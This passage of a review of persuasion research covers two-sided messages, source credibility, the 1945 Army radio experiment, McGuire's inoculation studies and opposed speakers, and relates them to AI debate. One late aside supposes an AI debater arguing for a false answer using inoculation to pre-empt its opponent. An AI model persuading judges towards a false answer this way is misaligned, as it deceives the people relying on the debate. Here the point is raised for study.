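| Prior attitude, low or moderate knowledge | 15 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Prior attitude, high knowledge | 14 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

In the first row, d = 0.75 converts to an r of about .35. A binomial display of that r shows the credible source succeeding with 68% of people and the other source with 32%. For the last row, the figures are 56% and 44%. Knowledge made a significant difference only among people without a prior attitude. Those who already had an opinion relied on it whether they knew much or little. Repetition may also matter. Among people with no prior attitude, the effect was 0.78 for those who received the message once and 0.53 for those who received it more often, though this difference just missed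 statistical significance.

Kumkale and colleagues think that people in the first row use the source as a shortcut because they have little else to go on. The rapid decline in that row supports this reading, since the effect of credibility fell by 0.39 over time, while messages with no named source lost only 0.07 of their effect. If two-sided adverts follow the same pattern, admitting a flaw could work against an advertiser later, because the flaw is part of the message while the trust attaches to the source. A buyer may still remember that the boots wear out when she no longer gives the advertiser credit for telling her.

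These comparisons between rows are weaker evidence than comparisons within them. The experimenters assigned sources at random but not topics, and the coders judged from the topic whether participants were likely to have an opinion. Studies of fictitious products may therefore differ from studies of gun control in ways other than whether participants had an opinion.

We also can't apply the effect sizes directly to two-sided messages, because an expert and a discredited source differ in credibility much more than two versions of an advert do. If admitting a flaw raised credibility by a quarter of that difference and attitudes moved in proportion, the gain would be about d = 0.19 for people who are new to the subject and 0.06 for well-informed people with an opinion, or r of about .09 and .03. The first gain is about as large as the average advantage of refutational messages, but the second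 is so small that the admitted flaw could easily outweigh it. An advertiser launching an unknown brand therefore has more to gain from admitting a flaw than a campaigner in a town that has argued about fluoride for months.

The effect of two-sided adverts also seems to depend on how sceptical people already are of advertising. In three experiments by Hernandez and colleagues, more sceptical consumers found two-sided adverts more credible than one-sided ones, and this made them more willing to buy. Less sceptical consumers trusted both kinds equally and were equally willing to buy. The sceptics trusted the two-sided adverts as much as other people did, which counts against earlier researchers' definition of scepticism as a tendency to disbelieve adverts of every kind.

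The boots example partly explains this result. Suppose a sceptic thinks that only 20% of advertisers are candid, while a trusting buyer thinks that 90% are. After the candid advert, both are certain that the advertiser is honest, so the sceptic's trust has risen much more. If warmth is again worth three points and durability one, the candid advert is worth 3 points to the sceptic and the boastful one about 2.1. For the trusting buyer, the figures are 3 and about 3.4, so the admission should make the boots less appealing to her. Hernandez and colleagues found no such loss among less sceptical consumers. Perhaps real buyers don't reason this precisely, or the flaws admitted in the experiments' adverts were too minor to matter to them.

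### Credibility outside advertising

Cornelis and colleagues tested messages against binge drinking and marijuana on 853 pupils aged 15 to 19 from five secondary schools in Flanders. Each pupil read one of eight two-sided messages, which gave a main argument against the behaviour and a secondary argument in its favour. Four of the messages also rebutted the secondary argument. Because there was no one-sided group, the experiment can show the effect of adding a rebuttal, but not whether mentioning the other side raises credibility.

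The researchers expected the answer to depend on the topic and the type of argument. They thought teenagers already see marijuana as having good and bad sides, so mentioning both would add little to the source's credibility, whereas mentioning something good about binge drinking would look voluntary and therefore honest. They also thought emotional arguments would seem more relevant than rational ones, because teenagers drink and smoke for pleasure. They therefore expected a rebuttal to help most when a message had only one of these advantages. The pupils rated the source and the message on seven-point scales.

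| Topic and arguments | Source, no rebuttal | Source, rebuttal | Message, no rebuttal | Message, rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binge drinking, emotional | 5.52 | 5.27 | 5.22 | 4.99 |
| Binge drinking, rational | 4.83 | 5.43 | 4.31 | 5.16 |
| Marijuana, emotional | 5.19 | 5.42 | 4.74 | 5.10 |
| Marijuana, rational | 5.15 | 5.21 | 4.86 | 5.08 |

On average, a rebuttal raised the source's credibility rating by about 0.16 points and the message's by about 0.30. Most of both gains came from the rational message about binge drinking, the only one for which the rebuttal significantly improved both ratings. For the emotional message about marijuana, it significantly improved only the message's rating. For the other two messages, neither rating differed significantly. The researchers had predicted roughly this pattern.

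The explanation for this result is less secure. The pupils rated marijuana at 2.53 on a scale from very negative to very positive, where 4 meant partly both. That is higher than their 1.93 for binge drinking, but still fairly negative and hardly ambivalent. They also rated the "emotional" messages at 3.37 on a seven-point scale from rational to emotional, which is on the rational side of the midpoint. Each row also rests on a single pair of messages, so the rational message about binge drinking may have had an unusually good rebuttal, or the version without a rebuttal may have been unusually weak.

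The experiment also measured how credibility related to the pupils' attitudes and intentions. Pupils who found the message more credible liked it more (a correlation of .52) and were slightly more negative about drinking or smoking (−.16), but their intentions to drink or smoke were almost the same as other pupils' (−.07). Squaring that last correlation shows that credibility accounted for about half a per cent of the variation in intentions. A credible message had little influence on people who already had a view of the subject, as Kumkale and colleagues would lead us to expect.

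The more credible message can be the less persuasive one. *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (2022), by John Kerr and colleagues, reports two experiments in the United Kingdom, one on COVID-19 vaccines and one on nuclear power. Participants read either a conventional persuasive text or a balanced one that gave risks as well as benefits, stated how uncertain the evidence was and corrected likely misconceptions in advance. People trusted the two vaccine texts about equally and were equally willing to get vaccinated after reading either one. On nuclear power, they trusted the balanced text more, but those who read the persuasive text supported nuclear power more strongly.

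The balanced texts differed from the persuasive ones in several ways, so sidedness alone may not explain the results. They also aimed to inform readers rather than persuade them, so they weren't strictly two-sided persuasive messages, and weaker support for nuclear power wasn't necessarily a failure. If the persuasive text made people more favourable than the evidence warrants, the balanced text left them better informed. To test this, the researchers would have needed to ask questions with known answers.

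## Prior attitude and education

Two-sided messages help in some cases and hurt in others, so researchers have long looked for audiences that respond better to one form than the other. The traits they have discussed most are whether people already agree with the message and how much schooling they have had. Interest in both goes back to an experiment the US Army ran in April 1945.

### The Army's radio programmes

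Early that year the Army feared that soldiers expected the war to end quickly and that this optimism was hurting morale, so it issued a directive to impress on them how much work remained. The producers of its orientation programmes often argued over whether to mention the other side of a case, and three psychologists, Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield, used the new topic to test the question. They published the results in 1949 in *Experiments on Mass Communication*, and Schramm (1954) reprinted their account in *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication*.

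The experiment compared two radio programmes in which a commentator argued that the Pacific war would last at least two years after victory in Europe. The one-sided programme took 15 minutes and covered the distances involved, Japan's stockpiles, the large Japanese army that American troops had not yet met, and the determination of the Japanese people. The two-sided programme repeated all of this and added four minutes on American advantages, such as naval superiority and Japan's shipping losses.

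The commentator mentioned each advantage where it was relevant and argued that the war would still be long. He didn't deny that the advantages were real, so the programme falls somewhere between a refutational and a non-refutational message. He also gave the opposing case much less time than his own.

In the first week of April, men from eight training companies filled in a survey that included questions about the war. A week later the researchers picked platoons at random from each company. Eight platoons heard the one-sided programme, eight heard the two-sided one, and eight heard neither, as a control group. Only about 70% of the men turned up each time, so the researchers had before-and-after answers from 625 men, 214 for each programme and 197 controls.

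Hovland and colleagues worried that soldiers who knew they were in an experiment would give the "proper" answers. They presented the first questionnaire as a general War Department survey and the second as a chance to say what the men thought of the programme. Both were anonymous, and the researchers matched each man's two questionnaires using details such as date of birth and years of schooling.

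The main question was how long the war with Japan would last after V-E Day. The researchers counted a man as changing his mind if his estimate moved by at least half a year. They calculated each group's net change by subtracting the percentage of men who shortened their estimate from the percentage who lengthened it. They then subtracted the control group's net change from the listeners', since a week of war news could also change people's minds. For example, if 50% of listeners lengthened their estimate, 8% shortened it and the control group had a net change of 2%, the programme's net effect would be 40%.

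Men who initially expected a war of less than two years counted as unfavourable to the commentator's conclusion, and those who expected two years or more counted as favourable. The table gives the net effects for these groups and for men with different levels of schooling.

| Audience | One-sided programme | Two-sided programme | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected a short war (unfavourable) | 36% | 48% | +12 |
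| Expected a long war (favourable) | 52% | 23% | −29 |
| Had not finished high school | 46% | 31% | −15 |
| Had finished high school | 35% | 49% | +14 |

The unfavourable men outnumbered the favourable ones by about three to one, so the two programmes had almost the same effect on the sample as a whole, roughly 40% and 42%. An experimenter who looked only at the averages would have concluded that sidedness didn't matter.

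Textbook writers drew a simple rule from these results. A persuader should give both sides to people who disagree or are well educated, and one side to people who already agree or have had less schooling.

### One small group behind half of the rule

Hovland and colleagues also split the men by opinion and schooling at once, and the result fits the rule badly.

| Schooling and first estimate | One-sided programme | Two-sided programme | Difference |
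|---|---|---|---|
| Not finished high school, short war | 44% | 51% | +7 |
| Not finished high school, long war | 64% | −3% | −67 |
| Finished high school, short war | 30% | 44% | +14 |
| Finished high school, long war | 39% | 54% | +15 |

The two-sided programme did better in three of the four groups, including high-school graduates who already agreed with the commentator and less educated men who disagreed with him. It did worse only with less educated men who agreed, and both negative differences in the first table come from this group. If we take the figures at face value, a persuader should use a two-sided message unless the audience both agrees and has little schooling.

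The group was also small, with roughly 30 men per programme, judging by the sample sizes that Hovland and colleagues give for the other men. A difference of 67 points therefore represents about 20 men. The researchers calculated that chance would produce a difference this large less than once in 100 times, but they warned that the results for such small groups were unstable. They also treated the men as independent in this calculation, although each platoon had listened together.

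The evidence about unfavourable men is weaker still. Their 12-point difference is at best about twice its standard error, again treating the men as independent. If answers within a platoon were correlated at only .05, the standard error would be about 40% larger, and the difference would no longer be clearly different from zero.

Hovland and colleagues suggested that the two-sided programme failed so badly with men who agreed with it because some of them were hearing the strong points on the other side for the first time. A man who had never thought about Japan's shipping losses might begin to doubt his estimate when the commentator mentioned them. This explanation is about what the men knew, which neither their opinion nor their schooling measures directly.

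### Persuaded of the wrong answer

These figures measure persuasiveness, but we can also check the men's estimates against what happened. Germany surrendered in May 1945 and Japan about three months later, in August, so the men who had expected a war of less than two years were right.

Both programmes therefore moved many of these men further from the truth. The two-sided programme, the form textbooks recommend for an opposed audience, moved more of them. The commentator wasn't lying. He took his material from official releases, most military experts agreed with his conclusion, and hardly anyone knew about the atomic bomb.

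We can't tell from the percentages how many harmful reversals took place. A man who moved from six months to a year counts as persuaded, although he still correctly expected less than two years. If we treat the question as a choice between less and more than two years, only a man whose estimate rose past two years went from a right answer to a wrong one.

The rule would also be awkward to apply to an AI debate. Judges often lean towards one answer before they hear any arguments, which makes them a favourable audience for one debater and an unfavourable one for the other. According to the rule, the first debater should leave out the opposing case and the second should discuss it.

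### Testing the rule on other studies

Allen's 1991 meta-analysis compared studies of favourable and unfavourable audiences. The average r was .082 for unfavourable audiences and .002 for favourable ones. Two-sided messages therefore had a small advantage with people who disagreed, as the rule predicts, but one-sided messages had no advantage with people who agreed.

Allen's table appears to give the Army experiment an r of .160 among opponents and −.230 among supporters. Converting the Army's percentages directly gives about .12 and −.30, so the signs match but the sizes differ somewhat. If r was strongly negative among supporters in the Army experiment, the other studies of favourable audiences must average slightly above zero for the overall figure to be .002, so the Army result looks like an exception.

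Allen rejected prior attitude as a moderator because the results within each group of studies still varied by more than chance would explain. This variation suggests that something else also affects the results, but it doesn't show that prior attitude has no effect.

A better reason to distrust the gap between .082 and .002 is that it may reflect the difference between refutational messages (.076 in Allen's collection) and non-refutational ones (−.060). If refutational messages made up 90% of the evidence from unfavourable audiences but only 50% of the evidence from favourable audiences, the expected averages would be about .062 and .008, even if prior attitude made no difference. This would account for two-thirds of the gap. Experimenters might well produce such an imbalance, because a writer facing a hostile audience has a reason to answer its objections.

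Allen also looked at education but mentioned the analysis only in an endnote, without figures. In O'Keefe's larger collection, neither prior attitude nor education had a substantial influence. On this evidence, the textbook rule is a poor guide to choosing a message.

O'Keefe's result does not rule out a difference between people, because a comparison of whole studies can miss it. Suppose that two-sided messages have an r of .10 among people who disagree and −.10 among people who agree. That would be a large difference by the standards of this research. But most audiences are mixed. If a study counts as having an unfavourable audience when 60% of its participants disagree, its expected effect is about

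.60 × .10 + .40 × (−.10) = .02.

A study in which 60% agree has an expected effect of −.02. The expected effects in the two kinds of study therefore differ by .04, although the effects on the two kinds of person differ by .20.

A difference of .04 would be hard to detect. Suppose a review compares 20 studies of each kind, each with about 190 participants, which is close to the average in O'Keefe's collection. If the true effects also vary for other reasons with a standard deviation of .12, the standard error of the difference is about .044. Reviewers would usually find no significant difference, and in nearly a fifth of cases their estimate would be in the wrong direction.

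Comparing studies can also suggest a difference between people that doesn't exist, as the example of refutational messages shows. The same can happen with education. Experiments on university students may differ from experiments on other adults in topic, setting and message length, so a difference in their results needn't be due to education.

A better method is to record people's opinions first, assign messages at random, and compare the effect among supporters and opponents in the same experiment. Hovland and colleagues did this, so their supporters and opponents heard the same two programmes in the same week. But researchers don't assign opinions or schooling at random, so men who expected a long war may also have differed from the others in what they had read, where they came from or how closely they followed the news.

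### Audiences who know the other side

Hovland and colleagues had expected opponents to prefer the two-sided programme. They reasoned that a listener who disagrees may rehearse his own arguments while the commentator speaks, and that he becomes distracted and annoyed if the commentator ignores them. This reasoning applies to anyone with an objection in mind, including a supporter who has heard it from a neighbour.

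An accident in the Army experiment let the researchers test part of this reasoning. Many soldiers hoped that Russia would join the war against Japan, but both programmes left out this possibility because official policy prevented them from taking a position on it. Less than a week before the men heard the programmes, Russia announced that it would not renew its nonaggression pact with Japan.

When the questionnaire asked which important facts were missing, 23% of the men who heard the two-sided programme named Russian help, compared with 13% of those who heard the one-sided programme. The omission seems to have been more noticeable once the commentator began discussing American advantages. The researchers then divided the men who had expected a short war by whether they had counted on a great deal of Russian help. Each pair of percentages below gives the one-sided programme first.

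| Men who expected a short war | Said it gave the facts well | Said it took all important facts into account | Net change to a longer estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted on much Russian help | 53% and 37% | 46% and 28% | 36% and 43% |
| Did not count on it | 56% and 61% | 44% and 46% | 36% and 52% |

Men who were counting on Russia thought the two-sided programme covered the facts worse than the one-sided programme, while the other men rated the two about equally. In a pretest in March, when Russian help was less important news, 347 infantrymen had considered the two-sided programme more complete. A month later, the same content made the programme look evasive, at least to men who knew what was missing.

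The experiment gives fair evidence that a conspicuous omission makes a two-sided message look less complete, but little evidence that it makes the message less persuasive. The differences in the ratings are nearly twice their standard errors. The two-sided programme's advantage in persuasion was 7 points among men who counted on Russia and 16 points among the rest. Hovland and colleagues thought this strongly suggested a loss of persuasiveness, but the 9-point difference is smaller than its standard error of about 11.

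The missing argument turned out to be a good one, since the Soviet Union declared war on Japan that August. An opponent in a debate would have had good reason to raise it.

Later experimenters studied people's knowledge of the other side more directly. Godwin Chu, in *Prior Familiarity, Perceived Bias, and One-Sided Versus Two-Sided Communications* (1967), proposed that people who know the opposing arguments see a one-sided message as biased and resist it, while people who don't know them have less reason to suspect the speaker. His results supported the idea that two-sided messages work better with people who know the opposing arguments.

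Similarly, Russell Jones and Jack Brehm found in *Persuasiveness of One- and Two-Sided Communications as a Function of Awareness There Are Two Sides* (1970) that one-sided messages were less persuasive when people were aware that the issue had two plausible sides. Brehm had earlier developed the theory of reactance, which holds that people push back when they feel someone is limiting their freedom to choose. On this view, a resident who knows there is a case against fluoride may feel that the writer of a one-sided letter is trying to make the decision for her.

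In *Counterargument Availability and the Effects of Message Structure on Persuasion* (1972), Glen Hass and Darwyn Linder asked where in a message a writer should answer an objection. Readers who already have the objection in mind may keep thinking about it until the writer deals with it. The fluoride supporter would then do better to discuss stained teeth near the beginning of her letter. But for readers who have never heard of the stains, an early mention could raise the doubt before she has made her case.

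Knowledge of the other side is a more plausible moderator than opinion or schooling because it fits the proposed mechanism. Opponents are more likely than supporters to know an objection, and educated people may know more objections than others, but there are many exceptions. If knowledge is what matters, opinion and schooling will only weakly predict the effect of sidedness. Experimenters can also randomly choose who is told the objections, but they can't randomly assign years of schooling.

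However, these experiments are a small part of the literature, and they measure persuasion. Someone who knows an objection may be harder to persuade with a one-sided message, even if the objection is mistaken.

### Strong and moral attitudes

People who disagree with a message differ in their reasons and in how strongly they hold their view. Xu and Petty (2021), in *Two-Sided Messages Promote Openness for Morally Based Attitudes*, asked whether a two-sided message helps more when people see their position as a matter of right and wrong.

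The first two studies in *When people hold morally-based attitudes, two-sided messages can encourage them to consider* (Young, 2021) had 375 participants in the United States and dealt with gun control and with letting Nazis speak in high schools. Participants stated their position and how much it was based on morality, then read a message that argued against that position. For example, people who opposed letting Nazis speak read strong arguments for allowing it. The two-sided version also acknowledged that some people might find this "too much" for high-school students.

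Afterwards, participants rated how open they were to reconsidering their position. Those with a stronger moral basis for their attitude were less open if they had read the one-sided message, but not if they had read the two-sided one.

Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of one variable depends on another. In a made-up example, openness and moral basis are each measured on a seven-point scale. Everyone scores 4 on openness after the two-sided message. After the one-sided message, people whose attitudes have the least moral basis also score 4, but the score falls by 0.3 for each extra point of moral basis, so people at the top of that scale score 2.2. The advantage of the two-sided message grows from zero to 1.8 points as moral basis rises.

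The same interaction could arise if everyone scored 3.5 after the two-sided message. The message would then reduce openness among people with the least moral attitudes and increase it only among those with more moral ones. A persuader can therefore use an interaction to learn who benefits most from a two-sided message, but not whether it is the better choice for everyone.

In their second study, Xu and Petty found that a two-sided message had a relative advantage with moral attitudes only if it treated the reader's side with respect. Young's example of an acknowledgement that failed is that gun ownership is bad because guns make upsetting loud noises. Supporters of gun control have better reasons, and a writer who mentions only the noise seems not to have listened to them.

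Across their studies, people's appreciation of the acknowledgement statistically accounted for its effect on openness. It is plausible that appreciation made people more open, but openness could also have made them more appreciative. The same uncertainty applies to credibility in advertising.

The final study was a preregistered replication, meaning that the researchers publicly recorded their plan before collecting data. According to Young, its participants did not think people should always wear masks outdoors during the COVID-19 pandemic. The two-sided message made them more open to wearing masks more often and increased their stated intention to do so.

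*Two-Sided Messages Promote Openness for a Variety of Deeply Entrenched Attitudes* (Xu and Petty, 2024) extended the work to topics that people consider less moral. Its three studies, with 963 participants, used other indicators of attitude strength, such as certainty. Two-sided messages again encouraged openness in people with strong attitudes, which suggests that the advantage isn't limited to moral questions.

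These results need not conflict with the meta-analyses, because openness is a different outcome from persuasion. Saying only that some people find a proposal "too much" is a non-refutational acknowledgement, and non-refutational messages on topics other than advertising are less persuasive on average. But a resident can become willing to hear more about fluoride and still vote against it. *Combining Order and Consistency Effects in Two-Sided Messages* points out that Xu and Petty's advantage appeared for openness and not for attitude change. It adds that some of their questions may measure whether people liked the message, and people can like a message without being any closer to changing their minds.

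It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from mentioning the other side and how much comes from politeness. *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate* tested counterarguments on 3,231 people in Britain and the United States, each on the issue that mattered most to them. People became more open to other views when the reply was respectful, and also when it used evidence instead of emotion. A stated willingness to compromise had no significant effect. The experiment didn't compare one-sided with two-sided messages, but it suggests that writers may be able to make readers more open by being respectful, without conceding anything.

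The homeopathy experiments in *Combining Order and Consistency Effects in Two-Sided Messages* are a harder test of the textbook rule, because they measured belief and included only people who disagreed with the message's conclusion. Only the third experiment included a one-sided message. All 516 of its participants believed that homeopathy works better than a placebo. One group read only the scientific consensus that it doesn't. Four other groups also read about individual studies that had found evidence in its favour. These four groups differed in which text they read first and in whether they rated the trustworthiness of research on homeopathy between the two texts.

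Afterwards, participants could answer that homeopathy works better than a placebo, that it doesn't, or that they had no idea. The one-sided message changed beliefs most often. Three of the four two-sided versions did significantly worse. The fourth, in which people read the favourable studies first and then rated the research, was not significantly worse, though this doesn't show that it was equally good.

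The rating in the middle seems to explain why that version did better. People who had just read about favourable studies tended to rate research on homeopathy as trustworthy. When they learned that the research as a whole contradicted their belief, they could reject it only by going back on their own rating. When people were asked for this rating, putting the favourable studies first increased the share who gave up their belief by 18 percentage points compared with the reverse order. The order made no significant difference when the rating was left out.

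These messages also gave the other side more support than Xu and Petty's did. Believers in homeopathy can use favourable studies to defend their belief, whereas acknowledging that some people find a proposal "too much" gives readers no such evidence. As in other experiments on corrections, people who gave up their belief became more accurate, but the researchers didn't test similar messages arguing for a false conclusion.

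## Resistance when the other side speaks later

Suppose the fluoride supporter's letter reaches residents two weeks before the vote, and her opponents write to the same people a week later. She cares how many residents still agree with her after reading both letters. Some experimenters have recreated this situation by giving people a message, attacking its conclusion with a second message, and measuring how much of the first opinion is left, which they call resistance. Resistance is a form of persuasiveness, not accuracy, because people who keep the opinion count as resistant whether or not it is true.

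### Soviet bombs and a second speaker

Arthur Lumsdaine, one of the psychologists behind the Army's radio experiment, published an early study of this kind with Irving Janis in 1953. According to Lowery and De Fleur's *Milestones in Mass Communication Research*, high-school students heard a recorded radio programme in which a commentator argued that the Soviet Union would not be able to produce atomic bombs in quantity for at least five years.

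In the one-sided version, the speaker said that Soviet scientists hadn't yet discovered all the crucial secrets, and that Soviet industry couldn't make many bombs even if they did. The two-sided version repeated these arguments and reached the same conclusion, but also discussed the main opposing arguments. For example, the speaker said that the Soviet Union had many first-rate atomic scientists and that its industries had recovered remarkably since the war.

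A week later, half of the students in each group heard a second speaker, who argued that the Soviet Union probably already had the bomb and would be making large numbers within two years. The other half did not, so there were four groups. The researchers asked the students how soon the Russians would be producing large numbers of bombs, once several weeks before the programme and again at the end.

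Among students who heard only the programme, the two versions changed opinions equally. Among those who also heard the second speaker, more of the change lasted if the programme had been two-sided. Meta-analyses of immediate attitude change may therefore underestimate the value of two-sided messages in any campaign with an active opponent.

Lumsdaine and Janis thought that the two-sided programme had led students to accept the conclusion with the opposing arguments already in mind. When the second speaker raised such arguments, these students had grounds for discounting them. The researchers called this inoculation.

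The two-sided programme contained both supporting and opposing arguments, so the experiment couldn't show which of them gave the protection. It is also unclear how far the commentator rebutted the opposing arguments rather than just mentioning them.

### Testing support and rebuttal separately

In *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (1961), the psychologist William McGuire separated supportive defenses from refutational ones. He chose four health beliefs that students accepted as truisms, such as "Everyone should see his doctor at least once a year," and wrote messages of about 600 words to defend or attack each one.

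A supportive defence gave two reasons for the belief, so it was in effect a one-sided message. For annual check-ups, the reasons in one version were that they catch illnesses early and reduce epidemics. A refutational defence raised two objections and rebutted them, but gave no reasons for the belief. In one version the objections were that check-ups would swamp medical facilities and interfere with specialization, and in another that they would encourage hypochondria and lead people with symptoms to wait for their next appointment. Some students read both kinds of defence, which together come closest to a refutational two-sided message.

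The attack argued one of the two pairs of objections at full strength, so a student who had read a rebuttal might face the same objections again or two new ones.

The participants were 168 psychology students at the University of Illinois, who thought they were taking a test of analytic ability. They had five minutes to read each passage and underline the crucial clause in every paragraph. They then rated their agreement with each belief from 1 to 15. Students who read nothing about a belief rated it 12.44 on average, and those who read only an attack rated it 9.94, a loss of 2.50 points. The table shows how much of that loss each defence prevented when it came before the attack.

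| Defence | Objections in the attack | Belief after the attack | Share of the loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any | 9.94 | 0% |
| Supportive | Any | 10.54 | 24% |
| Refutational | Already rebutted | 12.16 | 89% |
| Refutational | New | 9.96 | 1% |
| Both | Already rebutted | 11.51 | 63% |
| Both | New | 11.25 | 52% |

A rebuttal alone protected the belief almost completely against the objections it had answered, but gave no protection against new ones. Supporting arguments alone gave no significant protection. Students who had read both kept more than half of the endangered belief, whether the objections were new or already answered.

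They had also read twice as much in favour of the belief, but quantity alone doesn't explain the results. Adding support to a rebuttal helped only against new objections. If quantity were the whole explanation, the added support should have helped against every attack.

The supportive defence was also the only one that significantly strengthened a belief when no attack followed, raising it from 12.44 to 13.48. Students who read the supportive defence and then faced an attack averaged 10.54. An experimenter who measured opinions only after the first message would have judged the supportive defence the best of the four treatments.

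Based on these figures, the fluoride supporter should rebut her opponents' arguments in advance if she knows what they will write. If she doesn't know, she should rebut the most likely objections and also give reasons for the plan. However, McGuire warned that the results might not apply to controversial beliefs. People who already know that others disagree with them have a reason to pay attention to supporting arguments, so he expected support alone to work better with them and adding a rebuttal to matter less. This group includes residents who have argued about fluoride for months.

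McGuire also tested defences that came after the attack, and they worked about as well as those that came before it, although the term "inoculation" implies that the defence should come first. With both kinds of defence together, average belief was 11.93 when they followed the attack and 11.40 when they preceded it, a difference that could easily be chance. But the students read everything in one session. In a real campaign, residents who read an attack may talk about it or vote before the reply arrives.

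### Threat, practice or memory

McGuire explained inoculation by comparing the believer to someone raised in a germ-free environment. He thought people tend to avoid arguments against their beliefs, so they are confident of a truism but have little practice defending it. They pay little attention to more reasons for a truism, such as the value of brushing one's teeth, because those reasons seem obvious. A weakened objection shows them that someone could attack the belief, and this threat motivates them to find support for it and rehearse their defence. Fransen (2023) describes the treatment as a threat followed by refutational pre-emption, in which the message answers the objection before an opponent can use it.

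A student who had just read why check-ups wouldn't swamp the hospitals could simply remember the answer, so we don't need this theory to explain why rebuttals protected students against the objections those rebuttals answered. The theory is more useful for explaining why supporting arguments, which hardly helped on their own, helped against new objections once students had also read a rebuttal. If the rebuttal made them feel vulnerable, they had a reason to use the supporting arguments.

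Two earlier experiments had found that a rebuttal alone could also protect a belief against new objections. One had left two days between defence and attack, and the other a week. McGuire suggested that people who have never defended a truism need time to find arguments for it, and his students had no time. He predicted that protection against new objections would first grow and then fade as people lost interest in defending the belief.

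Later evidence only partly supports this account. A meta-analysis by John Banas and Stephen Rains (2010) found that inoculation protected people about equally well against rebutted and new objections. This fits the idea that a rebuttal does more than supply an answer to memorize. But they did not find that greater threat significantly increased resistance, or that protection grew before fading. Protection was about the same immediately and after a moderate delay, and declined after two weeks.

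Average resistance stayed flat over the first two weeks, but that doesn't refute McGuire's prediction about timing. People could forget the specific rebuttals while getting better at answering new objections, and the two changes would cancel out in the average. To test this, researchers would need to plot resistance to rebutted and new objections separately.

The finding about threat is a more direct problem for the theory, and an experiment on New Year's resolutions adds to that problem. In *Inoculating Resolve* (2022), inoculation messages made people feel that their resolutions were under threat. But on all three measures of resistance (attitude to the resolution, confidence, and intention to keep it), these people did no better than those who had received no message. Feeling threatened is evidently not enough to produce resistance. Resolutions may also fail for reasons that no rebuttal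 addresses, such as tiredness or habit.

Practice in rebuttal may depend on people doing the arguing themselves. In another experiment, people copied out statements, supposedly as handwriting samples. Those who copied statements supporting their attitude resisted a persuasive speech better than those who copied neutral sentences, but those who copied counterarguments did not. A comparison with people who could respond freely suggested that copying had kept participants from thinking of their own counterarguments. A persuader who supplies every answer may leave the audience with less practice than one who lets them work some out.

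### How long protection lasts

If protection fades after about two weeks, a rebuttal in the fluoride supporter's letter should still help when her opponents write a week later. A letter sent two months before the vote would protect less reliably. One experiment with 230 participants compared attacks two, four and six weeks after the inoculation and found that resistance weakened as the delay grew. A second inoculation message showed some promise for extending the protection. Participants still showed resistance after three attacks, so repeated attacks don't necessarily eliminate it.

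Research on misinformation has tested similar boosters, with mixed results. Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer* describes experiments with texts, games and videos. People who read a text and later received a booster were still protected after 30 days, but their advantage over people without a booster wasn't statistically significant. The booster for the game also had no significant effect. A booster for the videos, designed to improve memory, preserved the full original effect for 30 days.

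Memory also consistently predicted the effects of inoculation across these experiments, which makes the simple explanation of McGuire's results more plausible. But memory of particular answers can't be the whole explanation, because participants also applied what they had learned to unfamiliar examples of misinformation. They may have remembered a general way of recognizing misinformation.

### Protecting a mistaken belief

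McGuire's method doesn't require the defended belief to be true. One of his four truisms was that everyone should have a chest X-ray every year to detect tuberculosis. Health authorities have since abandoned annual X-rays for the whole population, so by current standards he was giving students defences for a mistaken belief. He didn't compare true beliefs with false ones, and his averages combine all four topics, so we can't tell how well this belief held up.

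The rebuttals also did not have to be sound to protect the students' beliefs. At the end of the session, McGuire told the students that he had prepared the messages "strictly for propaganda purposes" and without any necessary regard for the evidence.

The Soviet Union's first atomic bomb test, in August 1949, soon cast doubt on Lumsdaine and Janis's radio programme too. The commentator had claimed that Soviet scientists lacked crucial secrets, which was no longer true by then, if it ever had been. The students' estimates are harder to judge because the question didn't say how many bombs counted as "large numbers". Still, the students who kept the commentator's view were resisting a speaker who was closer to the truth about Soviet science.

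As with persuasiveness in general, inoculation raises accuracy across equal numbers of true and false beliefs only if it protects the true ones better. That could happen if objections to true beliefs are easier to answer convincingly. An experimenter could test this by writing equally careful defences of true and false claims and then attacking both. In an AI debate, a debater arguing for a false answer could also use inoculation, by rebutting a weak version of its opponent's best point before the opponent makes it.

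Some research on misinformation does measure something close to accuracy. Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* discusses a re-analysis of 33 inoculation studies, with more than 37,000 participants, that tested whether people had become better at telling reliable news from unreliable news or merely more suspicious of all news. In that re-analysis, inoculation improved discernment without making people generally more or less willing to believe what they read. This contradicted an earlier re-analysis of only eight studies.

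The researchers separated the two effects with signal detection theory, which distinguishes a person's ability to tell two things apart from their general tendency to say yes. Suppose people see equal numbers of reliable and unreliable headlines, and believe 70% of the reliable ones and 50% of the unreliable ones. Their accuracy is 60%. A warning that makes them more suspicious of everything might lower the figures to 60% and 40%, which would leave their accuracy unchanged. If the warning instead makes them better at telling the two kinds apart, they might still believe 70% of the reliable headlines but only 40% of the unreliable ones, and their accuracy would rise to 65%.

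The re-analysis is good evidence that inoculation can help people make better judgments, but the programmes it covers were designed to help people recognize unreliable news. The purpose of McGuire's defences was to keep people believing something that someone else had chosen.

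## Experiments with two opposed human speakers

In the experiments on resistance, the second speaker served mainly to test whether the first speaker's effect on the audience would last. Other researchers give the two sides equal standing and study what an audience concludes from the disagreement. Each side has its own advocate, or is at least presented in its own words, so these experiments resemble AI debate more closely than experiments with a two-sided message from one author do.

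Four lines of research have used two opposed human speakers. They differ in whether the question has a correct answer and whether either speaker responds to the other.

| Research | Is there a correct answer? | Do the speakers answer each other? |
|---|---|---|
| Competing political frames | No, the questions depend on values | No |
| Opposing expert witnesses | Not for the verdict, but the experimenters know which testimony is flawed | The second expert sometimes criticises the first |
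| Rebuttal of science denial | Yes, for the factual claims | The advocate for science answers the denier |
| False balance in the news | Yes, both for the claim and for how far experts agree | Usually not |

### Competing political frames

A frame presents an issue to draw attention to one consideration over others. In *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing* (2004), Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault asked people whether they would allow a hate group to hold a political rally. 85% were in favour when the question opened with the importance of free speech, compared with 45% when it opened with the risk of violence.

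That gap corresponds to an r of about .42, roughly four times the median effect of the message design choices that meta-analysts have pooled. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because these frames push opinion in opposite directions instead of towards one conclusion. Still, a 40-point swing from one phrase suggests that opinions on the rally depended heavily on who framed the question.

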